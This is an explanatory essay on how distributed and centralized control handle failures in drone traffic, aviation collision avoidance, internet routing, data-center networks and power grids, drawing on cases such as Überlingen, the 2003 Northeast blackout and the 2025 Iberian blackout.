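The central system had the most near-collisions, or intrusions in which drones came close enough to hit each other. Its drones flew straight on when the plan turned out wrong. CORDIS's *Metropolis 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project, notes that central planning was no safer than relying only on in-flight avoidance, even in simulations without random disturbances. Rogue drones that ignored all the rules caused the fewest extra intrusions in the hybrid system.

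This experiment supports combining plans with reactions more strongly than it supports local control, because the central and decentralized systems differed in when decisions were made as well as who made them. No team built a center that watched drones in flight and ordered them to turn, as human controllers do with airliners. Metropolis II therefore did not show whether such a center could keep up with 2,000 drones. The decentralized system did spread delays most evenly, partly because it had no planner to hold back low-priority flights.

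### How drone companies share the sky

Regulators have so far had small drones coordinate through a shared protocol instead of a central controller. In the United States, each company runs or hires a software service that reserves blocks of airspace for the times when its drones will pass through them. The service uses a shared directory to find other services with plans nearby, gets those plans directly from them, and routes its own drones around the reserved blocks. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration let two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, share airspace near Dallas in this way, without observers on the ground watching the drones. The agency proposed general rules for such services in August 2025. European rules that took effect in 2023 let countries set up zones where drones must use certified services, which approve ordinary flights first come, first served.

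These arrangements mostly coordinate plans before take-off, as the central system in Metropolis II did, though today's traffic is far thinner. A company that files early gets the airspace even if a later flight needs it more, so the system resembles ration-by-schedule without the exchanges. Researchers are still looking for ways to manage denser traffic without a center, for example in *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks* (2026).

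### When the controller and the device disagree

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) as a last line of defense. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and estimates when they will be closest. If another aircraft gets too near, TCAS first issues a warning, called a traffic advisory. Typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The devices on the two aircraft exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

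On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing cargo plane and a Tupolev airliner were approaching the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. Zurich controlled the airspace, and one controller was working there alone while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the last minute before the planes collided.

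Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic. Seven seconds later, the controller, who had noticed the problem late, ordered the Tupolev to descend quickly. With 36 seconds left, just as the Tupolev's pilots pushed the nose down, their TCAS called "climb, climb" and the Boeing's called "descend, descend". The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his order and told the Tupolev's crew that the other plane was on their right, although it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

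The planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller, or if both had followed TCAS. The controller had given the Boeing no instructions, so under his plan it would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below, though closer than the rules allowed. Under the TCAS instructions, the Tupolev would have climbed as the Boeing descended. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and descended while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended.

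The rules of the time did not clearly settle whether crews should follow TCAS or the controller. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) reports that American regulations put TCAS first, but those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the point. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the pilots' guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as putting the controller first. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines planes with 677 people on board nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an order that conflicted with TCAS.

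In November 2003, ICAO ruled that a resolution advisory from the onboard collision-avoidance device takes precedence over a controller's instruction. The device has fresher information than the controller and instructs both aircraft at once, though a rule that put the controller first would also have ended the ambiguity. The controller's first order to the Tupolev took almost eight seconds to say. The Boeing's crew reported its descent by radio 23 seconds after the advisory and 13 seconds before the collision. Until such a report arrives, a controller cannot know which way the devices are sending the planes.

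The precedence rule works only if crews follow it every time, even when a controller sounds certain. BFU, quoted by FlightGlobal, notes that the design of TCAS requires crews to follow every resolution advisory. At Überlingen, TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev to climb until the collision, even though the plane was descending. A later version, 7.1, depends less on perfect compliance because it is better at reversing both instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

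## Why did large networks centralize routing, and what did it cost them?

The internet has no central authority to assign routes the way a flow manager assigns landing slots. Independent networks settle on routes through BGP, which usually finds working paths but isn't designed to find the best ones overall. In the early 2010s, Google and Microsoft centralized routing inside their own networks to fill expensive long-distance links. This saved a great deal of capacity, but faults in the control systems then caused some of their worst outages, and both companies have since looked for ways to break up the controller.

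### How independent networks choose routes

A network that wants to receive traffic announces its block of addresses to its neighbors. A neighbor that accepts the announcement can add its own name to the path and pass it on, so a network three steps away receives a path with three names. A network rejects any path that already contains its own name, which prevents loops.

A network often learns of several paths to the same addresses. It gives each path a private score, called local preference, based on its own policy, for example to favor a neighbor that pays it, and picks the path with the highest score. If scores are equal, it picks the path that crosses the fewest networks, and a fixed rule breaks any remaining ties. It uses the chosen path and, if its policy allows, announces only that path to other networks.

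This process doesn't minimize any total. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) shows that the most it can reach is an equilibrium in which each network has the best path available given its neighbors' choices. Pigou's drivers reach a similar equilibrium.

### Policies that never settle

Some combinations of routing policies have no equilibrium. Suppose networks A, B and C each have a direct link to a destination. A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A, but each does so only when that neighbor is using its own link. Suppose A starts on its own link. C switches to the route through A, so B has to use its own link. A then switches to the route through B, which forces C back to its own link. B then switches to the route through C, which forces A back to its own link, and the cycle repeats.

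Griffin and colleagues call such a circle of conflicting preferences a dispute wheel. They proved that if a network has no dispute wheel, exactly one stable set of routes exists and the protocol always reaches it. If it has a dispute wheel, there may be no stable set or several. For instance, when two networks each prefer to go through the other, either one can end up carrying the other's traffic, depending on which switches first. A single broken link can also leave a network that had one stable set of routes with none.

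Gao and Rexford, in *Stable Internet routing without global coordination*, found rules that prevent these conflicts and that each network can follow without consulting the others. The rules depend on who pays whom. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while peers exchange traffic without charge. Each network should prefer routes through its customers to routes through peers or providers. It should not pass on routes from one peer or provider to another. No network may be its own provider, either directly or through a chain of other providers.

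To see why this works, suppose the destination in the example is a customer of A, B and C. A may prefer the route through B to its direct link to the destination only if B is also A's customer. By the same reasoning, C must be B's customer and A must be C's, which makes the forbidden circle. The rules mostly match the networks' own interests, since customers bring in money and carrying traffic between two providers costs money. This is probably why persistent cycling was still only a theoretical worry when Labovitz and colleagues studied internet routing in the late 1990s.

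### Why a repair takes minutes

Even well-behaved policies can settle slowly. Suppose A, B and C all have direct links to a destination, and the destination goes offline. A drops its direct route but still has B's on record, so it announces a path through B. B and C likewise announce paths through A. Both of these new paths include A itself, so A rejects them and has no route left. B still has a possible path through C and A, and C has one through A and B, so each announces it. Those paths are dead too, but B and C discard them only in the next round. Routers usually wait about 30 seconds between announcements about the same destination, so each round can take that long.

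Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues (2001), in *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence*, measured this delay, or convergence time, on the internet. Over two years they sent more than 250,000 artificial faults to five large commercial providers, using their own test addresses, and recorded how more than 25 providers reacted. When a main route failed and a backup was available, the switch took three minutes on average and sometimes up to fifteen. Many engineers had believed it took 30 seconds or less. During the switch, the loss of test packets rose 30-fold and their travel time four-fold. The researchers traced nearly all of the delay to the waiting timers and to how certain manufacturers had programmed their routers, and proposed small changes to shorten it.

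In 2017, a network operator reported on a mailing list that incoming traffic could still take 5 to 15 minutes to settle after losing a link to a provider. Snijders (2017), in *Soliciting your opinions on Internet routing*, suggested closing a router's BGP sessions before restarting it, so that other networks can find new routes while the old one still works. This helps only with planned repairs.

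### One false announcement

On February 24, 2008, Pakistan's government ordered internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom did this by announcing 256 of YouTube's addresses as its own, so that it would receive their traffic and discard it. The announcement should have stayed inside the company's network, but the company's provider in Hong Kong, PCCW, accepted it and passed it on to the rest of the world.

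YouTube announced these addresses as part of a block of 1,024, and routers follow the announcement for the smallest block that contains an address. Much of the world's YouTube traffic therefore went to Pakistan. About 80 minutes later YouTube announced the same 256 addresses, and then announced them as two blocks of 128, which took precedence over the false route. The incident ended when PCCW withdrew the route, a little over two hours after it began.

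Every router had followed its rules. The protocol had no central controller that could fail, but one message still affected networks worldwide because they accepted their neighbors' announcements without checking them. Many networks now check announcements against signed records of who may announce which addresses. Bad routing information can also harm a network without redirecting its traffic. In 2023, a burst of routes from outside led the Australian carrier Optus's routers to disconnect themselves.

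### Why rivals have no common optimizer

A central optimizer for the whole internet would need data on each network's costs, contracts and spare capacity. Network operators keep this data secret from competitors and would have reasons to misstate it. The best plan for everyone would also require some operators to carry traffic at a loss, and nobody could force them to comply.

Even the smaller task of checking policies for conflicts is hard. Operators could list their policies in a shared registry, but many don't want to reveal them. Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of policies has any stable solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. The answer can also change when a link breaks.

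Rival power companies accept a common dispatcher, but they sell an interchangeable product over a shared grid, and monitors can compare their bids with their costs. Internet providers have no equivalent, and their networks cross most of the world's borders. Mahajan and colleagues proposed that neighboring providers negotiate in pairs, which would require much less of them than accepting a common dispatcher.

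### Filling the links

These obstacles disappear inside a network with one owner. Google's B4 network connects its data centers, and *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) explains why the company chose central control for it. Operators typically ran long-distance links at 30 to 40 percent of capacity on average so that traffic would still fit after a failure. This meant paying for two to three times the capacity they used, which would have been too expensive at Google's rate of growth.

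Central traffic engineering, in which one program assigns traffic to paths for the whole network, raised B4's average link use to about 70 percent, with some links at nearly 100 percent. The program avoids waste that routers acting separately cannot detect. Suppose cities A and B each want to send 10 units of traffic to city Z, and every link can carry 10. Traffic from A can go through M or take a longer route through N, but traffic from B can only go through M. If A reserves first, it takes the shorter route through M, leaving no capacity for B. A central program would send A's traffic through N, so the network could carry all 20 units. The early power-line deals that Mansur and White describe wasted capacity in the same way, because whoever reserved first kept the space.

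Microsoft built a similar system called SWAN. According to Krentsel and colleagues, earlier research found that central traffic engineering could, in the best reported case, raise network use by 60 percent over the reservation protocol that B2 uses. Jain and colleagues compared B4's program with plain shortest-path routing on a day of real traffic and found 14 percent more throughput on average.

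The average improvement in network use understates the value of central control, because a company has to build for its busiest hours. Jain and colleagues give the example of an important weekly copy that takes eight hours and needs half the capacity of the shortest path. Moving it to another path improves average use over the week by only 5 percent, but halves the capacity the company has to install.

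Central control is only part of the reason B4 can run its links at 70 percent. Most of B4's traffic consists of bulk copies between data centers, which can slow down when a link fails. The central program mixes these copies with urgent traffic on every busy link, so there is always bulk traffic to delay when urgent traffic needs the room. Google also owns the applications at both ends and can limit how fast they send. An internet provider with millions of customers who won't accept delays could not run its links this full, even with a central program.

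### What breaks when a controller runs the network

B4's control system has many parts, and each of them can fail. Some services collect the state of the links and the demand, and others install the new routes. A dedicated network of several thousand devices connects the controllers to the routers, and the old protocols keep running as a fallback.

Krentsel and colleagues sorted the 41 largest B4 outages over four years by root cause. The control system was the only cause of 42 percent and a partial cause of another 10 percent. Faults in the forwarding equipment alone caused 32 percent.

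In one case, a bug caused the service that reports the network's layout to omit several links. The central program worked correctly from this incomplete map, but it crowded traffic onto the remaining links and caused more than 50 percent packet loss for several minutes. In another case, a missing setting led a management system to shut down regional controllers during routine maintenance, causing an outage that covered a large area and lasted several hours.

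Designers usually protect against losing the controller by having routers "fail static", or keep following their last valid instructions. Jain and colleagues preferred this because hardware had proved more reliable than control software. The old routes still work as long as the links do. B4's first large outage began when someone gave a new switch the same identification number as an existing one, which overloaded the control software at Google's biggest site. Traffic on centrally assigned paths through the site kept flowing on the old instructions. But the controller could not create new paths there, so any link failure during that time would have left traffic on failed paths.

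Routers that lose their controller keep following its last instructions, which become less suitable as the network changes. Suppose two links of 100 units each normally share 150 units of traffic, and engineers take one out of service for repair. The controller puts 100 units on the other link and holds back 50. If the routers lose the controller just before the repaired link comes back, they will keep holding back 50 units even though that link is empty. Something similar happened on B4 when a misconfigured switch cut off part of the control network while engineers were returning capacity to service after maintenance. The routers kept following their old instructions and did not use the restored capacity, and severe congestion lasted until engineers found and fixed the fault.

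Falling back to the old protocols has a different weakness, because they ignore capacity. If a network runs at 70 percent of capacity because a central program spreads the load, the old protocols can send far too much traffic over the short routes.

### Putting the optimizer in every router

As a remedy, Krentsel and colleagues propose a design without a central controller, in which every router holds a map of the whole network.

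1. Each router measures its own links, their free capacity and the traffic it needs to send to each destination. It sends this to its neighbors in a numbered message, and they pass it on until every router has it.
2. Each router feeds its map into the path-finding program that the central controller runs today. The program plans all traffic, including traffic that starts elsewhere, because each router needs to know how much room the others will leave.
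3. When a packet enters the network, the router there writes the complete list of links into the packet's header.
4. Each router along the way reads the first link on the list, removes it, and sends the packet over that link.

The third step removes the need for routers to agree. If the entry router writes "link A, then D, then G" into the packet, the packet takes those links even if a router in the middle would have chosen differently, so routers with different maps cannot send it around in circles. If link D has just failed, the router next to it adds a prepared detour to the packet's list until the entry router learns of the failure and picks a new path. Long lists were once impractical, but modern routers can handle 12 links, enough for Google's current paths.

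The new design converged 120 to 150 times faster than B4, mainly because it doesn't have to install paths across the network. B4's controller has to prepare every router along a new path, wait for all of them to confirm, and then switch the entry router to that path, so the slowest router determines how long installation takes. In the new design, each router changes only its own table, and installation took about a thousandth of the time. Failure notices also arrived about 20 times sooner because they traveled directly from router to router. Computing the paths took about 35 percent longer because a router's processor is weaker than a data center's.

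The service impact also fell. At the 98th percentile of simulated events, the most urgent traffic had 2.2 bad seconds, about 66 times fewer than the 146.9 under central control. The least urgent had 57.3, about 20 times fewer than 1,122.9.

Google's own engineers and their university collaborators made these measurements. The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because the figures for central control come from a working network, while the new design ran on a router in a laboratory. The researchers estimated the travel time of its messages from an existing protocol and simulated its effect on traffic. The gain was much smaller against B2's protocol, with an average of 29.8 seconds instead of 106.6, because nearly all the time on that larger network goes into computing paths.

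Much of the gain over B4 also comes from writing the path into the packet. A central controller could do this too, and would then have to update only the entry routers. Krentsel and colleagues call this a promising improvement to central control, though they expect it to remain slower than a purely local change. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the long chain of equipment between B4's controller and its routers than against central decisions.

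The decentralized design was proposed to prevent complex outages, but it is still unknown whether it would. Krentsel's February 2026 talk, *Decentralizing Software Defined Networking*, still relied on laboratory tests and simulations and reported no deployment. The talk also describes a separate project that checks a controller's inputs against independent measurements from the network, because many outages begin with wrong inputs. The decentralized design would need such checks too, because a router that reports false capacity or demand gives every other router wrong information. Krentsel and colleagues list protection against this as an open problem.

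### Cutting the controller into slices

*Decentralized cloud wide-area network traffic engineering with BLASTSHIELD* (Krishnaswamy, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the SWAN outage that led Microsoft to replace its single controller. A partly failed web request triggered a bug that made the controller remove all its routes from the routers. Traffic fell back to shortest paths, and two links, whose wrong settings for this fallback had been harmless until then, drew more traffic than they could carry. The controller could have restored its routes in three minutes, but a second bug made it treat the recovering routers as under maintenance and leave them alone. Some internal applications reacted to the delay by marking their traffic as more urgent, which made the congestion worse.

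SWAN had backup copies of its controller with an accurate view of the network throughout, but they didn't help because the copy in charge was still running, though incorrectly. BlastShield, which replaced SWAN, therefore divides the network into regional slices, each with its own controller. Every controller gathers its own data and computes paths for the entire network, but it can program only the routers in its slice. The controllers never communicate, so one cannot pass its errors to another.

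Controllers with different data could send a packet in circles if one routes traffic for a city through its neighbor's slice and the neighbor routes it back. Microsoft prevents this by listing in advance the orders in which traffic may cross slices. All the controllers share this list, so engineers check it for loops before installing it. Microsoft considered writing whole paths into packets, as Google proposes, but its routers could handle only four labels per packet, too few for more than half of the computed paths.

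Krishnaswamy and colleagues simulated the failure of the largest slice's controller, using real demand from July 2021. The network lost 9.5 percent of its most important traffic with one controller for the whole network, and 3.9 percent with ten slices. Nearly all of the improvement came once they had split up Europe and North America, because cutting a small slice from the edge leaves a failure in the largest slice as damaging as before. Slicing slightly increased the demand that the network could not serve, from 0.27 to 0.42 percent in the worst of 20 simulated sets of link failures.

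BlastShield has carried Microsoft's traffic since 2020, which is stronger evidence than a laboratory test. Engineers can now install new software in test sites first, then in the least important slice, and stop if something breaks. Krishnaswamy and colleagues report that failures in slices with new equipment and software never had a global impact. Meta also splits control of its backbone, but into eight parallel networks that each span the world.

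### When the slices disagree

When controllers work independently, each estimates demand from its own readings, and the estimates differ. A single controller avoids this problem. Devraj, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2025) found in *Stable and Fault-Tolerant Decentralized Traffic Engineering* that on a large commercial network, two controllers' estimates for the same period differed by more than 10 percent for a quarter of all pairs of places.

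Small differences in the data that controllers use can lead them to choose very different routes. Suppose 150 units of traffic must cross two slices of a network, each with its own controller, by a northern or a southern path. The first controller plans to send 100 units north and 50 south, and the second plans for 50 north and 100 south. Both plans are sound, but the first controller sends 100 units north into the second slice, where the second controller has left room for only 50. Devraj and colleagues found that such mismatches could overload links by 30 percent.

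The cause is the type of calculation that traffic engineers normally use, a linear program, whose best answer can jump when the data barely changes. If one controller puts the cost of the northern path at 1.00 and the southern at 1.01, it sends everything north. Another that has the two figures reversed sends everything south. Devraj and colleagues' system, Symphony, adds a penalty that grows with the square of the traffic on each path. For a share $x$ sent north, with costs $c_N$ and $c_S$, each controller would minimize

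$$c_N\,x + c_S\,(1-x) + \lambda\left[x^2 + (1-x)^2\right]$$

The best share is then $x = \tfrac{1}{2} + (c_S - c_N)/4\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the first controller sends 52.5 percent north and the second 47.5 percent, so they nearly agree without communicating. The power regions that negotiated a flow between them also used a squared penalty, in their case to keep their proposals from swinging.

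In simulations, Symphony's excess traffic was zero on average and, at worst, a fourteenth of BlastShield's. Krishnaswamy and colleagues had been less worried about disagreement between controllers. In their 30 days of measurements, controllers' splits differed by 0.15 or more for only 3 percent of demand, and they kept 15 percent of capacity free to absorb surprises. They divided the network into slices by geography, so only 10 percent of demand crossed a boundary.

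The two groups also count blast radius differently. Krishnaswamy and colleagues count the traffic that is lost after the routers fall back to shortest paths. Devraj and colleagues count all the traffic that a faulty controller handles, even if most of it would still arrive. By that measure, their slices expose 15 percent of traffic to any one fault, compared with roughly 70 percent under BlastShield, where traffic can pass through several slices. They say Google's proposed design exposes all traffic because its routers rely on a central source of demand data. But in that design, as Krentsel and colleagues describe it, each router measures its own demand, so there is no central source to fail, though every router's plan still depends on all the others' reports.

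Devraj and colleagues also found that the slices that best contain a fault have the most disagreement between their controllers' plans. If one slice holds most of the large senders, a single controller plans most of the traffic and there is little disagreement, but if that controller fails, nearly everyone is affected.

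## How does a local failure spread through a whole system?

Dividing a network among several controllers limits the damage one faulty controller can do. But failures can also spread through the network itself, because the working parts have to take over the load of the failed ones. The extra load can disable more parts, causing a chain of failures called a cascade.

### Three lines into a city

Suppose three identical power lines carry 60 megawatts each into a city, and each can carry 80. A tree touches one line, and a protective device called a relay disconnects that line. The other two must now carry 90 megawatts each, so their relays disconnect them too. The city loses all 180 megawatts although only one line had a fault.

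If the operator disconnects 20 megawatts of customers, two lines are just enough to carry the remaining 160. The operator has to do this before the relays act, and it means deliberately blacking out people who still have power.

The operator could also have run the lines less full from the start. When one of $n$ equal lines fails, the others can carry the load only if each was running at no more than $(n-1)/n$ of its capacity. The limit is 67 percent for three lines and 90 percent for ten. Grid operators follow a more general rule, called N-1, under which the loss of any single component must not start a cascade. NERC's policy in 2003, which the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* quotes, gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to prepare for the next one. In the example, two lines running at 80 could not survive another loss, so the operator would have half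 an hour to supply half of the city's load from elsewhere or disconnect that half.

### Failures that skip their neighbors

In a larger network, the extra load can land far from the first failure. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a simple model in which every node sends one unit of traffic to every other node by the shortest path. A node's load $L_j$ is the number of these paths that pass through it, and its capacity is

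$$C_j = (1+\alpha)\,L_j$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of spare capacity. Removing a node forces traffic onto new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails as well, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

In a ring of five nodes, numbered 1 to 5, where each pair exchanges one unit of traffic, each node relays traffic for one pair, so its load is 1. With 50 percent spare capacity, it can handle 1.5. If node 1 fails, the chain 2–3–4–5 remains. Nodes 2 and 5, which were next to the failed node, now relay nothing. Node 3 relays traffic between 2 and 4 and between 2 and 5, so its load rises to 2, as does node 4's. Nodes 3 and 4 were the farthest from the original failure, but both are now overloaded and fail, leaving nodes 2 and 5 cut off from each other.

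*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) reports similar jumps when a single line fails in a model of the British high-voltage grid, and concludes that a local view is not enough to judge what a failure will do. A node's load is also a poor guide to the effects of its failure. In *Predicting the cascading dynamics in complex networks* (2022), the failure of one node in a standard 118-node test grid brought down nearly 40 percent of the nodes, while the failure of another with a similar load brought down only a few. Motter and Lai found that networks with very unevenly spread load are most at risk, because losing one key node can be enough to cause a large collapse.

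These models are crude because they assume electricity takes the shortest path, when it actually spreads over all available paths. They can show that distant failures are possible, but not how likely such failures are on a particular grid.

Connections between networks can either absorb a cascade or spread it. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) uses a model in which an overloaded node passes its load to its neighbors. In this model, a few links to another network make the largest cascades rarer, because the other network takes up some of the excess load. With too many links, large cascades become more frequent again, because cascades from the other network spread in more easily and each new link adds load to the whole system. The best number of links for one network is not the best for the system as a whole, which suffers larger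 cascades than it would with fewer links.

### Too little overview: Ohio, August 2003

On August 14, 2003, a cascade that began in northern Ohio cut power to an area with about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). North America then had about 140 control areas, each of which balanced its own supply and demand. Eighteen reliability coordinators above them oversaw larger regions. The utility FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio. Its coordinator, MISO, oversaw 37 control areas and had less authority over them than the neighboring coordinator, PJM, had over its own.

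At 2:14 in the afternoon, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing one event. New events piled up behind it, and at 2:41 the software's server failed. The software moved to the backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about both failures and restarted the first server, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not ask the control room whether they did. The control system was still collecting correct measurements, but the operators did not know that they had to search through them by hand.

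From 3:05 onward, three of FirstEnergy's largest lines touched overgrown trees and tripped, although none was overloaded. AEP, the utility to the south, noticed trouble on a line it shared with FirstEnergy and called three times. FirstEnergy's operators compared such reports with their own outdated information and discounted them.

MISO could have caught what FirstEnergy missed, but its state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements, was not working properly for most of the time between 12:37 and 3:34. The Task Force's interim report attributes this to human error and the loss of a line in another company's area. MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals. At about 3:33, an AEP operator asked PJM to order a reduction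 in power transfers to relieve a threatened line. The reduction needed was so large that nobody had made it by the time the line tripped.

Between them, the four control rooms had most of the information they needed, but no one put it together. FirstEnergy's computer failure also stopped its automatic control of generators twice, for about 15 minutes each time, with no apparent effect on the blackout. Losing the control center's overview did more harm because it left the operators unable to respond.

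Even a working overview might not have been enough. FirstEnergy had not properly studied how losing several lines would affect its system, and the Cleveland area lacked an adequate automatic scheme for cutting load when voltage fell. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) places responsibility on the people and organizations who should have prepared for such events, and rejects the idea that a failed alarm or a tree caused the blackout.

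### Relays that spread a cascade, and relays that stop one

Shortly after 4:05, the cascade began to move too fast for operators. Zone 2 and zone 3 relays, which served partly as backups for relays elsewhere, tripped some of the lines in Ohio and Michigan. Such a relay trips its line when the ratio of voltage to current is low, because a low ratio can indicate a distant fault that the nearest relay has failed to clear. A heavily loaded line with sagging voltage also has a low ratio, so an overload can trip the relay when there is no fault.

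The Task Force estimates that if relays had not disconnected the overloaded lines, they might have stayed in service for 20 to 30 minutes before they heated up and sagged into something. One line lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. In that time operators might have recognized the problem and cut load, as in the three-line example. The relays protected the lines but left operators without that time, and thousands of further events followed between 4:10:36 and 4:13.

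By contrast, the relays that cut off customers when frequency drops are meant to stop a cascade. This under-frequency load shedding works in stages. Suppose part of a grid breaks away with 1,000 megawatts of demand and 850 of generation, and its relays cut 100 megawatts at each of three successively lower frequencies. After two cuts, demand is 800 and frequency recovers. If there are only 600 megawatts of generation, demand is still 700 after all three cuts, and frequency keeps falling. The generators' own relays then disconnect them to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

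Cleveland is an example of the second case. Relays there cut about 1,750 megawatts of demand within 11 seconds, but frequency kept falling and power plants tripped, including a nuclear unit producing 1,223 megawatts.

On November 4, 2006, overloads split the continental European grid into three parts. The western part was about 9,000 megawatts short, and its frequency fell from 50 hertz to about 49 within seconds. Relays in many countries cut off roughly 17,000 megawatts of demand, partly to make up for small generators that had also disconnected. More than 15 million households lost power, but the frequency stopped falling and the grid survived. Control centers had no time to choose which customers to cut, but engineers had already chosen them, and each relay needed only its own frequency reading to act.

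### Thousands of devices with one threshold

Load-shedding relays have staggered settings so that they cut only as much load as necessary. If thousands of devices share one setting, they can all disconnect at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

Germany found this problem in its rooftop solar panels before it caused a blackout. In the 2000s, German rules told small solar systems to disconnect as soon as frequency reached 50.2 hertz, a sign of too much generation. The rule was harmless while there were few panels, but by about 2011, systems with this setting could produce roughly 10,000 megawatts on a sunny day. The continental grid kept only 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve for sudden losses. A modest excess of power could have made these systems disconnect together, causing a shortage much larger than the reserve could cover.

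Under the new rule, solar systems reduce their output gradually, by 40 percent for each hertz above 50.2. At 50.3 hertz, 10,000 megawatts of panels would cut 400 megawatts instead of all 10,000. A 2012 German ordinance required retrofits of more than 300,000 existing systems. Older inverters that could not reduce output gradually were set to shut off at different frequencies between 50.3 and 51.5 hertz.

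Data centers in Virginia caused a similar problem on the demand side. On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line. Faults are often temporary, so automatic equipment reconnects a line after a short pause to test whether the fault has cleared. This fault was permanent. The equipment tried three times at each end of the line, and the fault caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, all of it at data centers.

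No utility equipment had disconnected the data centers. Many had controls that counted voltage dips, typically switching to backup power after three within a minute and staying there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid with it and did not return for hours. Both the reconnection equipment and the counters worked as their owners intended, but nobody had checked how they would interact.

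Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who designs power systems for data centers, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no single setting was wrong. The data center campuses responded the same way because companies had copied the same designs from one to the next. Grid operators had planned for the sudden loss of large power plants, but not of this much demand.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, after another line fault in northern Virginia. PJM reports that a first wave of data centers, drawing 2,970 megawatts, switched to backup power. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the two waves combined. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requiring data centers and other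 large computing sites to stay connected through faults that the grid clears normally.

The Australian carrier Optus had the same kind of failure in its routers on November 8, 2023, when about 10 million customers lost service. Optus told a Senate inquiry that a software upgrade at an exchange run by its parent group had changed the routes its network received. The new routes exceeded a safety limit on about 90 important routers, and each cut itself off from the core of the network. The limit, the manufacturer's default setting, keeps a router from taking in more routes than it can handle. This is sensible for one router, since the others can carry its traffic. But all of these routers had the same limit and received the same update, so none were left to carry the traffic.

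### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power after a final sequence of events that lasted about 90 seconds. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes many interacting causes. Central operators and local devices each followed rules that suited their own tasks, and together these rules let the voltage rise.

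Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spain's higher limit left little room before relays would disconnect generators to protect them from high voltage.

Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate, first in one area and then between distant parts of the European grid. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, switching on more lines and reducing exports to France. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that these steps damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

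The voltage rose because a power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on voltage and hardly changes with load, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 units and absorbs 100 when heavily loaded, for a net absorption of 40. At half the current it absorbs only 25, so it adds 35 units to the grid, which pushes the voltage up.

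Spain's operator could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. It had disconnected some when the voltage was low during the oscillations. Staff had to decide on each reconnection and carry it out manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

The local rules at the power plants did not do enough to limit the rising voltage. Most large wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98 this removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption while the voltage was already rising. Conventional plants were supposed to help control the voltage,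 but some did not deliver the reactive power the rules called for, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. EPRI, an American power industry research institute, adds that the number of large generators able to control voltage was at its lowest in recent years.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of absorption |
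| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar power trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar power trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops sending power to France |
| 12:33:29 | The whole system is down |

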